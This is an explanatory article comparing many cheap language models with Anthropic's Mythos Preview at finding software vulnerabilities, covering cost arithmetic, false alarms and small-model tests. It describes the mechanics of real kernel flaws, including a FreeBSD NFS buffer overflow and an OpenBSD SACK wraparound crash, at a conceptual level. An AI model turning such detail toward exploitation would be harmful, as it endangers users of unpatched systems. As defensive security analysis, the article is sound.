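# Many small models against one frontier model in finding software vulnerabilities

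## The claim and the steps of finding a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash it or take control of the machine it runs on. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak procedures and controls, but this dispute concerns flaws in code. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a CVE, an identifier in a shared public list. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

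Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automated tests. More recently they have also used language models, the AI behind chatbots, which can read code. On 7 April 2026 the US AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company chose not to release it to the public. Within two days Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, replied that the software around a model matters more than the model. He argued that many cheap models reading all the code can find more vulnerabilities than a single expensive model reading only selected parts.

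### A missing length check

*CWE-120*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the non-profit MITRE, includes an example of a program that sets aside space for a 20-character surname, asks the user to type one, and copies the input into that space without checking its length. If the user types 24 characters, the surplus overwrites whatever is next in memory. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses the surplus carefully may get the machine to run commands. This flaw is called a buffer overflow. It is a type of memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Memory-safety bugs are common in C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers.

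The most discussed flaw in the dispute is hardly more complicated. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a mistake that had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. A function copies data from a network packet into a space that holds 96 bytes, but the only check on the data's length, which is outside that function, allows up to 400 bytes.

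### Why mature code still contains flaws

That is a long time for a simple mistake in code that anyone can read, but it is not extraordinary. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs of every kind in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The average bug went unnoticed for 2.1 years, and the longest-lived, a buffer overflow, for 20.7. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, looked at the kernel fixes that carry a CVE and found older flaws. Their median age was 3.1 to 3.4 years for those repaired from 2022 to 2025 and 4.9 years for those repaired in 2026, when a quarter were more than ten years old.

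By the third quarter of 2026, kernel code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times its historical rate. The increase was largest for the oldest code, and there was no sign yet that the supply of bugs was running out. Old code doesn't gain bugs when nobody changes it, so Beale attributes the increase to better detection. He calls the evidence that AI caused it strong but circumstantial.

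Flaws last so long partly because of the limits of fuzzing, the standard automated test, which feeds a program millions of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework, after seven years of fuzzing. The tests had reached only about 19% of its code. In other projects, testers had overlooked a library that the program depended on, or had concentrated on the code that reads files and neglected the code that writes them. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line many times without triggering the fault. In GitHub's demonstration, a fuzzer executed a small function 1,910 times and missed a division by zero that occurs only when the input is 4,312. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the public announcement of Mythos Preview, reports that automated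 tools had hit a faulty line in the video library FFmpeg five million times without catching the fault, which appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices. Ordinary video uses a handful.

Meanwhile, maintainers keep adding code. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) recounts a study by Ozment and Schechter of 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Over 7.5 years, the rate of vulnerability reports about the original code fell, but the median vulnerability survived at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding more. Repairs also add vulnerabilities. In Beale's data, every hundred kernel fixes led to about eight further fixes within two years.

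The flaws left in mature software are a mixture of subtle ones and plain ones in unread code. Carlini and colleagues describe both kinds without quite reconciling them. They write that almost all the trivial bugs are gone from heavily audited code, so whatever remains is hard to find. But they also remark, of the FreeBSD mistake, that models can search files which people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. Much of the argument between Anthropic and AISLE depends on how many of the remaining flaws are of each kind, since wide reading will find the plain ones but not the subtle ones.

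### Five steps

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort objects that Anthropic presented the search for vulnerabilities as a single ability, and divides it into five steps. Such a sequence of steps is called a pipeline, and the software that runs it is called a harness. The harness is everything around the model, including the code the model is given, its prompts and tools, and the checks on its output.

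The first step in finding a vulnerability is choosing which code to examine. A large project can hold hundreds of thousands of files, and only some of their functions deserve a close look. Choosing them takes a rough sense of where outside data enters a program, but the check has to be cheap enough to run on a great many files. Wrongly skipping a file is a serious error because no later step examines it.

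Detection means looking at the right piece of code and saying what is wrong with it. How much intelligence that takes depends on the flaw. To catch the FreeBSD mistake, a model has to notice that nothing limits the copied data to 96 bytes. Another of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, requires a chain of reasoning about how 32-bit numbers wrap around. The wraparound leads the system to treat one number as both below one mark and above a higher one. A scanner's recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that it finds.

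The next steps are triage and verification. Triage discards weak reports with little effort, and verification establishes that a remaining report is real, for example by making the program crash on a test input. A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that does not exist, and a scanner's precision is the share of its reports that are real. A model doing triage must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong, which is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities. Fort blames a flood of bad reports for the end of curl's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws in the widely used data-transfer tool.

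Patching means writing a fix that removes the vulnerability without breaking anything else. The edit is usually short, with a median of seven lines in Beale's kernel data, and old flaws don't take longer edits than new ones. But the model has to work out what the original programmer intended, and a maintainer has to accept the patch.

Exploitation turns a flaw into a working attack, often by combining several flaws. It requires long planning and some invention, and Anthropic reported its biggest improvement over its previous model at this step. Fort considers exploitation largely irrelevant to defenders, who can fix a flaw without knowing how to attack through it. That seems mostly right, though Carlini and colleagues give a counterexample. They might have concluded from the FreeBSD source code alone that a standard compiler defence made the overflow harmless. They discovered that the defence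 did not apply there only when they tried to exploit the overflow.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.

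Carlini and colleagues describe a simple harness. The program under test and its source code sit in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy is an agent, meaning it can run the program as well as read the code. It looks for a possible bug, runs the program to test it, and repeats this until it submits a report with a demonstration or concludes there is no bug. A final copy reviews the reports and drops those that are valid but minor. Professional human reviewers check the most severe ones before Anthropic contacts the maintainers.

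This harness can verify memory-safety bugs almost perfectly with Address Sanitizer, a tool that halts a running program when it touches memory it should not. With an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the team sent 112 reports to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all were real. Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, don't cause a crash, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they lose most of that certainty with such flaws.

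About a thousand runs of the harness on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Anthropic therefore also relied on many passes rather than a single reading (a pass is one complete run of a scanner over a piece of code), using an expensive model on files that the model had ranked.

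The price has since fallen to about a third of the April figures. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the December 2026 version at $8 and $40 per million tokens. It is still available only to vetted organisations. Cost arguments based on the April price need adjusting.

### Fort's thesis

Fort's conclusion is that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", a moat being a lasting advantage over competitors. The reasoning borrows an idea from economics, the production function, which relates inputs to output. Fort names four inputs to finding vulnerabilities:

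- intelligence per token, or how good the model's reasoning is in each chunk of text it processes;
- tokens per dollar;
- tokens per second;
- the security expertise built into the harness and the organisation that runs it.

On this view, Mythos Preview maximizes the first input. In Fort's experience at AISLE, the other three matter as much, and sometimes more.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its active parameters, the ones it uses to process each token, largely determine its running cost. A small model is one that is cheap to run because it has few parameters, uses few per token, or is a vendor's low-cost tier. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and is usually expensive and closed. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. It need not be small. DeepSeek R1, for example, is open-weight and has 671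 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model that OpenAI offered in April 2026, is small and closed. Fort's *System Over Model* lists its price as $0.20 per million input tokens. Mythos Preview cost 125 times as much per input token.

Fort proposes scanning every file instead of guessing where to look. The argument is that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant model that has to choose where to search. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later compared this to a search for lost keys, in which a hundred competent people can check every room of a building while a genius is still working out where to start. On this view, finding zero-days depends more on searching widely than on intelligence.

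The analogy assumes that any model that looks at the right code will recognise the flaw. That is plausible when the code sets a limit of 400 on a space of 96, but much less so for the OpenBSD flaw. The analogy also leaves out false reports, of which there may be hundreds in a large codebase.

Fort supports the claim with AISLE's tests of small models on the bugs Anthropic had showcased, and with the resemblance between Anthropic's harness and those that AISLE and others had already built around various vendors' models. The resemblance shows that even Mythos Preview worked inside a system, but not that a different model in the same system would have found the same vulnerabilities.

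The thesis has also varied in strength. About a week after the first post, Fort called the two approaches "complementary, not competing". By June 2026, Fort accepted that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general and claimed only that AISLE matches it, and sometimes beats it, at finding zero-days.

### Four claims in one

It helps to take the thesis apart, since its pieces can be true or false separately and each needs its own kind of test.

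1. Small models can detect real vulnerabilities. To test this, give a small model code with a known flaw, and then the repaired version, because a model that objects to everything would pass the first half. A lot depends on whether the tester hands over the right function or leaves the model to find it.
2. Many passes, or many models, beat one. Running a cheap model repeatedly helps if it misses flaws by bad luck. Pooling different models helps if each has its own blind spots. A fair comparison holds the budget equal and counts the false positives, which pile up too.
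3. The harness adds more than the model. Here one has to run the same model in different harnesses, then different models in the same harness, and see which change moves the results further.
4. The whole arrangement is better. That could mean better per dollar, with more confirmed vulnerabilities for the same money once the cost of checking is included. Or it could mean better outright, finding more than the frontier model does at any price.

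Small models might well detect real flaws and still cost more overall than a frontier model if people have to spend weeks sorting their reports. Readers most easily stretch the claim about harnesses. Even if a good harness matters more than the choice of model, it could improve an expensive model as much as a cheap one, and a buyer who wanted to find the most vulnerabilities would then pay for both. Showing that cheap models are enough therefore takes separate evidence from showing that the system matters.

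### Who sells what

Most of the parties to this dispute have a commercial interest in it. AISLE sells systems, including Snapshot, a scanner that customers run on their own machines. The Next Web reports that AISLE claims Snapshot is ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos. Semgrep, which has also published comparisons, sells code-scanning software. Both companies benefit if buyers believe that the harness matters more than the model. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, so they benefit if buyers believe the opposite.

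The sides overlap somewhat. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a scanning product that now runs on Mythos 5.2. According to AISLE, Fort once held a research role at Anthropic. AISLE's investors include Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. These facts are a reason to give more weight to vulnerabilities that independent maintainers have confirmed than to benchmarks that a seller designed, though they don't make anyone's results wrong.

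## When many weak scans find more than one strong scan

Fort's argument for cheap models comes down to a multiplication:

expected finds = bugs in the project × share of those bugs in the files the scanner reads × chance of detecting a bug in a file it reads

A strong model does well on the last factor. A cheap model can bring the middle factor up to 100%, and may leave enough money to read everything again. Suppose one pass catches a particular bug with probability p, and the passes are independent of each other. Then k passes all miss the bug with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one catches it is

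1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, that comes to 67% after five passes and 89% after ten.

### A budget of $10,000

In an invented project, 10,000 files contain 20 bugs, and a buyer has $10,000 to spend. The strong model costs $20 a file, a little more than Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost on average, so the budget covers 500 files. The files it selects contain 40% of the bugs, and it detects 60% of those, so it finds 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8 bugs.

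The weak model costs $0.10 a file and has a 20% chance of detecting a bug in any one pass. Five passes over all 10,000 files cost $5,000 and find 13.4 bugs, almost three times as many as the strong scan for half the money. Fort is referring to this effect when he contrasts "a thousand adequate eyes" with a single brilliant one.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had already measured something similar on mathematics and programming problems. They let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. To estimate coverage for k attempts, they generated a larger batch of N attempts per problem and counted the C correct ones. The chance that k attempts drawn from the batch all fail is the number of ways to pick k from the N − C wrong ones, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all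 N. Coverage is one minus that chance, averaged over the problems.

One experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults from open-source projects, where each project's own tests check the repair. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt. With five attempts per fault, DeepSeek repaired 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% with one attempt per fault for $51.

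For the same amount of computation, the smaller of two Llama 3 models solved more mathematics problems, but the larger almost always solved more competitive programming problems. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none of those programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, and more attempts don't help if p is zero.

### Correlated misses

The formula assumes independence, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. An average p of 0.2 could mean that the model has a one-in-five chance of finding each bug, or that it often catches some bugs and never catches others. Suppose p is 0.4 for half the bugs in the example and 0 for the rest. One pass still finds four bugs on average, but five passes find 10 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 9.2 instead of 13.4, and even a thousand passes can't find more than 10. Any variation in p between bugs reduces the gain from repeated passes to some degree,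 because later passes keep finding the easy bugs again.

Uneven difficulty can greatly reduce how many problems repeated tries solve. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed attempts published by Brown and colleagues. A small Llama 3 model solved mathematics problems in 27% of its tries on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would be expected to solve 96% of them at least once. With the measured solve rate for each problem, the expected share is 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

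*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript projects. When a model found a flaw on the reference list, it usually found it every time. Of 158 such finds, 134 appeared in all five runs. In the largest project, one model missed every flaw of a certain type in all five runs. Repeating the scan would have added little in either case. Snyk, a security company, ran the test, and its own scanner supplied the reference list, so the list favours flaws that scanner can detect.

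Other tests found less consistency. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results in all three runs of an experiment. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) scanned a real production codebase twice with each of 24 combinations of model and agent software. An average scan found between 68% and 91% of what the two scans found together, depending on the model. A second scan is therefore often worthwhile, but it adds much less than it would if the two scans were independent. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeated scans by small models agree more than independent scans would.

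### What mixing models adds

A second model could find bugs that the first never finds. In the example, suppose another weak model has p = 0.4 on exactly the ten bugs that the original model always misses, and p = 0 on the others. Three passes by one and two by the other cost the same $5,000 and find 7.8 + 6.4 = 14.2 bugs, with a ceiling of 20. If both models always miss the same ten bugs, the total stays at 9.2 and the ceiling at 10. Iyengar proves that, when answers can be checked perfectly, moving some attempts to a second model helps only if that model does better on the problems that the first still fails.

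Models share many blind spots. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of the small Llama model and Google's Gemma-7B across mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 predicted if their failures were independent. In a related benchmark of 500 faults, SWE-bench Verified, all 175 submitted systems failed on the same 26.

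The evidence on vulnerabilities supports mixing models somewhat more. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across all their runs, and no single configuration found more than 160 of them. But only 38 of the 265 were found by just one model. In one condition of Simecek and colleagues' test, 11 of 95 flaws were missed by all ten small models.

In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, AISLE researchers Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026) ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities. They estimate that an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of them would cost $41 with repeated runs of the strongest model and under $1 with a mixture of cheap models. But they chose vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others. This excludes bugs that no cheap model can find, which would limit how many a mixture of cheap models could find in total.

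### False alarms and rare bugs

All these totals assume that somebody knows which reports are true. Brown and colleagues found that knowing this can matter more than coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On their mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised a small model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the standard methods for picking one answer from those attempts improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

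A vulnerability scanner has the further difficulty that bugs are rare. Suppose the weak model raises a false alarm on 2% of files in each pass. One pass then produces about 200 false alarms and four real finds, so 98% of its reports are wrong. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false positives because what it tests for is rare. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports very high proportions of false warnings on whole open-source projects, from traditional tools as well as from language models. Galea Curmi and Wilde's scans did much better, with 5.5% to 34.5% of security reports failing review, but they examined only about 150 files that a pattern search had picked out, and confirmed more flaws than there were files. A buyer can infer little about precision on a whole operating system from results on code with so many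 flaws.

More passes worsen the ratio of bugs to false alarms. In the example with correlated misses, the fifth pass adds half a bug and another 200 false alarms, for a total of 1,000. Real scans may behave similarly. In Tal and colleagues' test, 161 distinct reports matched nothing on the reference list, and 80 of those appeared in only one of five runs, although some of the 161 were probably real flaws.

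That difference suggests keeping only the reports that recur. If false alarms are spread randomly across files, requiring two alarms in five passes would leave about 38 false reports out of 1,000, and 6.6 of the 9.2 real finds. But some mistakes recur too. One of Snyk's projects contained a fake database function that only printed the query it received. In all 25 runs, the models reported that an attacker could inject commands into the nonexistent database.

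### What checking costs

Instead of counting repeats, the scanner can ask a model to triage each report. If triage keeps 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones, and the passes are independent, 12 true and 50 false reports remain. At $50 each, checking all 62 costs $3,100. With correlated misses, 58 reports remain and checking them costs $2,900. Either way, the buyer stays within the $10,000 budget. But if triage keeps half of the false reports, more than 500 reports remain and checking them costs about $25,000, five times the cost of scanning.

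The 90% rate has some support. When Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own findings, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and threw out 455 that they hadn't also kept under another report, a loss of about 10%. The 5% rate is a more hopeful guess.

A cost of $50 per check is at the low end of the range in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). The paper assumes that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, so a check costs between $50 and $500. At $500 each, checking even the 58 reports that survive careful triage costs $29,000. Pesoli and colleagues propose judging scanners by the cost of producing and checking all reports, divided by the number that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The result depends on what counts as genuine. Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports all described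 real faults, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 accepted vulnerabilities among them.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how a faulty check affects repeated attempts. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much stricter set on that program to see whether it was correct. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the strict ones.

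This can leave a weak model unable to match a strong one, however many attempts it gets. It happens when the strong model's first attempt is more likely to be correct than a weak model's program that has passed the tests. More attempts give the weak model more passing programs, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Easy problems yield a correct program early, so later attempts go to hard problems, where wrong programs are more likely to pass.

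Iyengar's later work turns this into a formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted for any reason with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, its chance of being right is

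(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.9, this ceiling is 82% if the checker accepts 5% of wrong attempts and 31% if it accepts half of them.

A bug hunter has one advantage here, because they don't have to submit a single answer. They can keep every surviving report, and a false one doesn't push out a true one. False reports therefore add checking work instead of capping accuracy. For memory-safety bugs, where a crash under Address Sanitizer is almost conclusive, f is close to zero and this extra work is small. Logic flaws have no such test, so the results of Stroebl and colleagues apply most strongly to them.

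Asking more models to judge each report doesn't reliably help. Iyengar compared a single vote with the majority of nine votes, drawn from eight AI judges. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the correct answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), with no overall gain. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of science questions, the majority helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra votes raise the ceiling only if they increase the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones.

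### If the strong model gets cheaper

If the strong model's price fell to $2 a file, it could read 5,000 files, which hold 80% of the bugs. It would find 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6 bugs, more than the 8.3 correlated finds left after the weak model's triage. Mythos still costs more than $2 a file.

In the table, the strong and weak models have the same false-alarm rate and the same 90% and 5% triage, except in the row with poor triage. Total costs include $50 for each check but not the cost of triage.

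| Scan | Bugs detected | True reports after triage | False reports after triage | Total cost | Cost per confirmed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, $20 a file | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 | $10,200 | $2,400 |
| Weak, independent passes | 13.4 | 12.1 | 50 | $8,100 | $670 |
| Weak, correlated misses | 9.2 | 8.3 | 50 | $7,900 | $950 |
| Weak, correlated misses, poor triage | 9.2 | 8.3 | 500 | $30,400 | $3,700 |
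| Strong, $2 a file | 9.6 | 8.6 | 5 | $10,700 | $1,200 |

On these terms the cheaper strong model is only just ahead, 8.6 bugs to 8.3, and a sixth weak pass would close the gap. The weak model also remains cheaper per confirmed bug. But the buyer can find more bugs by using both. For $1,000, the strong model can read the 500 most promising files after the weak scan has finished. If it detects 60% of the bugs that the weak model can't, it adds about two more, for a total of 10.5 at a little over $9,000. That estimate may be too high, since bugs that one model can't detect are probably harder for the other as well.

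Reading every file is also less cost-effective than the totals indicate. The less promising half of the project contains only four bugs but produces half of the false alarms. When misses are correlated, the weak scan costs about $2,300 per confirmed bug in that half, against about $600 in the other. A cheap scanner with a limited budget should therefore rank files too.

### The conditions for each side

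If both models' reports go through the same triage, the strong model confirms more bugs when

r × d > v × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Here r is the share of bugs in the files that the strong model can read within its budget, and d is its chance of detecting each of those bugs. On the right-hand side, v is the share of bugs that the weak model can detect at all, and p is its chance of detecting each of those in one pass. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.46. If d is 0.6, the strong model needs to read files that hold 77% of the bugs to match that.

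The weak model therefore has the advantage when the strong one is expensive, when bugs are scattered through code that no ranking would put near the top, and when most of them are obvious enough for a weak model to notice. It also needs a cheap and accurate way to discard false reports, or checking them will cancel the savings. In Iyengar's results on mathematics problems, the best choice depended heavily on the budget. Always choosing the strongest model was close to the best policy at large budgets, but the smallest budgets didn't cover a single attempt with it. Averaged over all budgets, that policy solved about 12 percentage points fewer problems than the best possible choice.

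The strong model has the advantage when it can guess where the bugs are, when many of the bugs require reasoning that the weak model never manages, or when every report takes hours of an expert's time. Lower prices also help the strong model. On competitive programming, Iyengar found that the strongest model was the best choice if the price per token was the same for all models or rose only with the square root of model size. A large enough budget helps too. With $200,000, the strong model in the example could read every file once at the original price and find 12 bugs, while the weak one would still find only 10.

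## Small models given the bugs that Mythos had found

AISLE published its first evidence in the same week as Anthropic's announcement. Fort took two of the bugs Anthropic had showcased, extracted the function containing each one, and gave each function to eight cheap models with a short explanation of the context. Each model got a single call, with no tools and no way to run the code. Another test used code that looks vulnerable but isn't. Since Fort had already chosen the code, these tests measure only detection.

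### What each task required

The FreeBSD bug, CVE-2026-4747, is the 17-year-old missing length check in NFS, the part of the system that shares files over a network. The vulnerable function rebuilds the header of an incoming request in a 128-byte buffer. The first eight fields take four bytes each, which leaves 96 bytes for the sender's credential, and a longer credential overflows the buffer. To find the flaw, a model has to subtract 32 from 128 and notice that nothing in the function limits how much of the credential is copied.

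All eight models found the bug. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens. DeepSeek R1 put the remaining space at 88 bytes. Fort calls that arguably the most precise answer, but R1 seems to have counted two of the eight fields twice.

Fort then told seven of the models which of FreeBSD's usual defences were absent and asked how serious the flaw was. All seven reasoned sensibly about it. But when Fort added that the overflow was too small to hold the attack Mythos Preview had built, none found Mythos's way around this. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

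The OpenBSD bug is much harder. It is in the code for selective acknowledgements, or SACK, with which a receiver reports the stretches of data that have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the gaps. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes the function as 179 lines long, with no obviously dangerous copy to spot. The difficulty is in following a list of gaps as acknowledgements arrive and change it. A model has to combine three facts:

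- The code never checks that a reported stretch starts no earlier than the oldest unacknowledged data.
- Sequence numbers wrap around, so a stretch with a carefully chosen start can pass two comparisons that should exclude each other.
- If the update then deletes every gap in the list, the code tries to attach a new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the system crashes.

Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, got the A+ for explaining the whole chain and proposing essentially the fix OpenBSD adopted. Gemma 4 31B got a B+ for tracing the crash, although it noticed neither the missing check nor the wraparound. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort counted only the top two answers as successes.

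The code that only looks vulnerable is a short Java program from the OWASP benchmark, a public set of simple security exercises. It appears to contain an SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed by a user become part of a database command. The program makes a list of three items with the user's text in the middle, deletes the first item, and reads the item at position 1. Java counts positions from 0, so the program reads the last item, a harmless constant, and the user's text never reaches the database command.

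Fort tried more than 25 models on this program and describes the results as close to inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, but the full results show little relation between size and success. GPT-OSS-20b answered correctly, while GPT-4.5 failed three times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently misread the list. However, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also answered correctly, and the cheapest GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 models failed, as did GPT-OSS-120b. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, so many of the larger models that failed were already old when the post appeared.

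### The same function after the repair

Soon after publication, Chase Brower, a reader, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and reported on X that the model still called it vulnerable. Fort accepted this as a fair test and ran most of the models on both versions, generally three times each. The models found the bug in every run on the flawed version, but only GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired version all three times.

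| Model | Java program | FreeBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code, correct runs | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Wrong | Found | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wrong | Found | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Wrong | Found | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | C |
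| Codestral 2508 | Wrong | Found | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Right in 3 of 4 runs | Found | 2 of 3 | F |

Fort calls this pattern a jagged frontier, meaning that skill at security tasks doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, generation or price. The best model at one task may be poor at the next. The table fits this description, but each column tests a single piece of code, and most of the OpenBSD grades come from a single answer, so some of the changes in ranking could be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, got the Java program right in one of three tries.

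The results on repaired code are more consistent, and they make the eight-out-of-eight result less meaningful. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 had perfect recall on this bug, but they also flagged the repaired function in every run, so a maintainer couldn't have used their reports to tell whether the bug was there.

The six models with three runs each raised 12 false alarms in 18 readings of the repaired code. At that rate, a project with one flawed function and 999 sound ones would yield about 666 false reports along with the true one. The proportion in a real project should be lower, because a freshly repaired function is unusually hard to judge when it looks almost exactly like the flawed version, and Fort concedes that the prompt probably pushed the models towards reporting something. The models' most common argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD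 stores the length as a type that can't be negative.

GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score is also less reliable than it looks, because a model that is right 70% of the time will be right three times in a row about a third of the time.

Fort replies that false alarms like these are why the harness matters, since its triage step has to catch them. That's a reasonable plan for building a scanner, but the first tests had no triage step, so they didn't show a small model doing the job.

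### Isolated code and leading prompts

Most critics objected to how much help the models received. An issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, *Dissecting Mythos, The $0 Security Stack, GitHub Action Red Team Framework*, calls the post "highly misleading from an experimental design point of view". The small models didn't have to search for anything, and Fort had tailored each prompt to its bug. On the forum Hacker News, johnfn pointed out that the FreeBSD prompt contained only 27 lines of the function, after an introduction that explained where the data came from. For the OpenBSD bug, the prompt asked the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around.

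For OpenBSD, the prompt revealed the wraparound, which is the difficult part. Help matters much less for FreeBSD, where the function is short and the missing limit is obvious.

The programmer antirez tried GPT-OSS-120b on the OpenBSD bug and was unconvinced by its apparent success. He argues that weak models report a missing check and a possible overflow because both are familiar types of bug, without understanding why the combination is dangerous. Stronger models, in his view, hallucinate less, so they report nothing until they are strong enough to see the real problem. If he is right, running a weak model repeatedly won't help, because its chance of finding this bug is zero on every run. The GPT-OSS-120b answer that Fort graded A+ went beyond naming familiar bug types by including a worked example with specific packet values, but the model wrote it after being given the hint.

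Fort had listed several of these limits in the original post: the models were given the vulnerable function and often hints, so their results are an upper bound on how well they would do in an autonomous scan, and none of them had tools or could run code. Fort also writes that Mythos is almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". The main defence is that a good harness would narrow a codebase to the relevant function anyway, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's do.

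Anthropic's evidence also omits how many false alarms Mythos's unfiltered output contained. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that without this information, nobody can tell whether the showcased bugs are representative.

### Whole files instead of single functions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published ten days after the announcement, tests how much the isolation had helped. It covers the same two bugs and five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Semgrep asked each model to find the vulnerability in the whole file, then repeated the test with only the function that contained it. Each model had eight tries at each task. The table counts the runs in which the main finding was the right flaw, even if the explanation was incomplete.

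| Code supplied | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenBSD, function only | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, function only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

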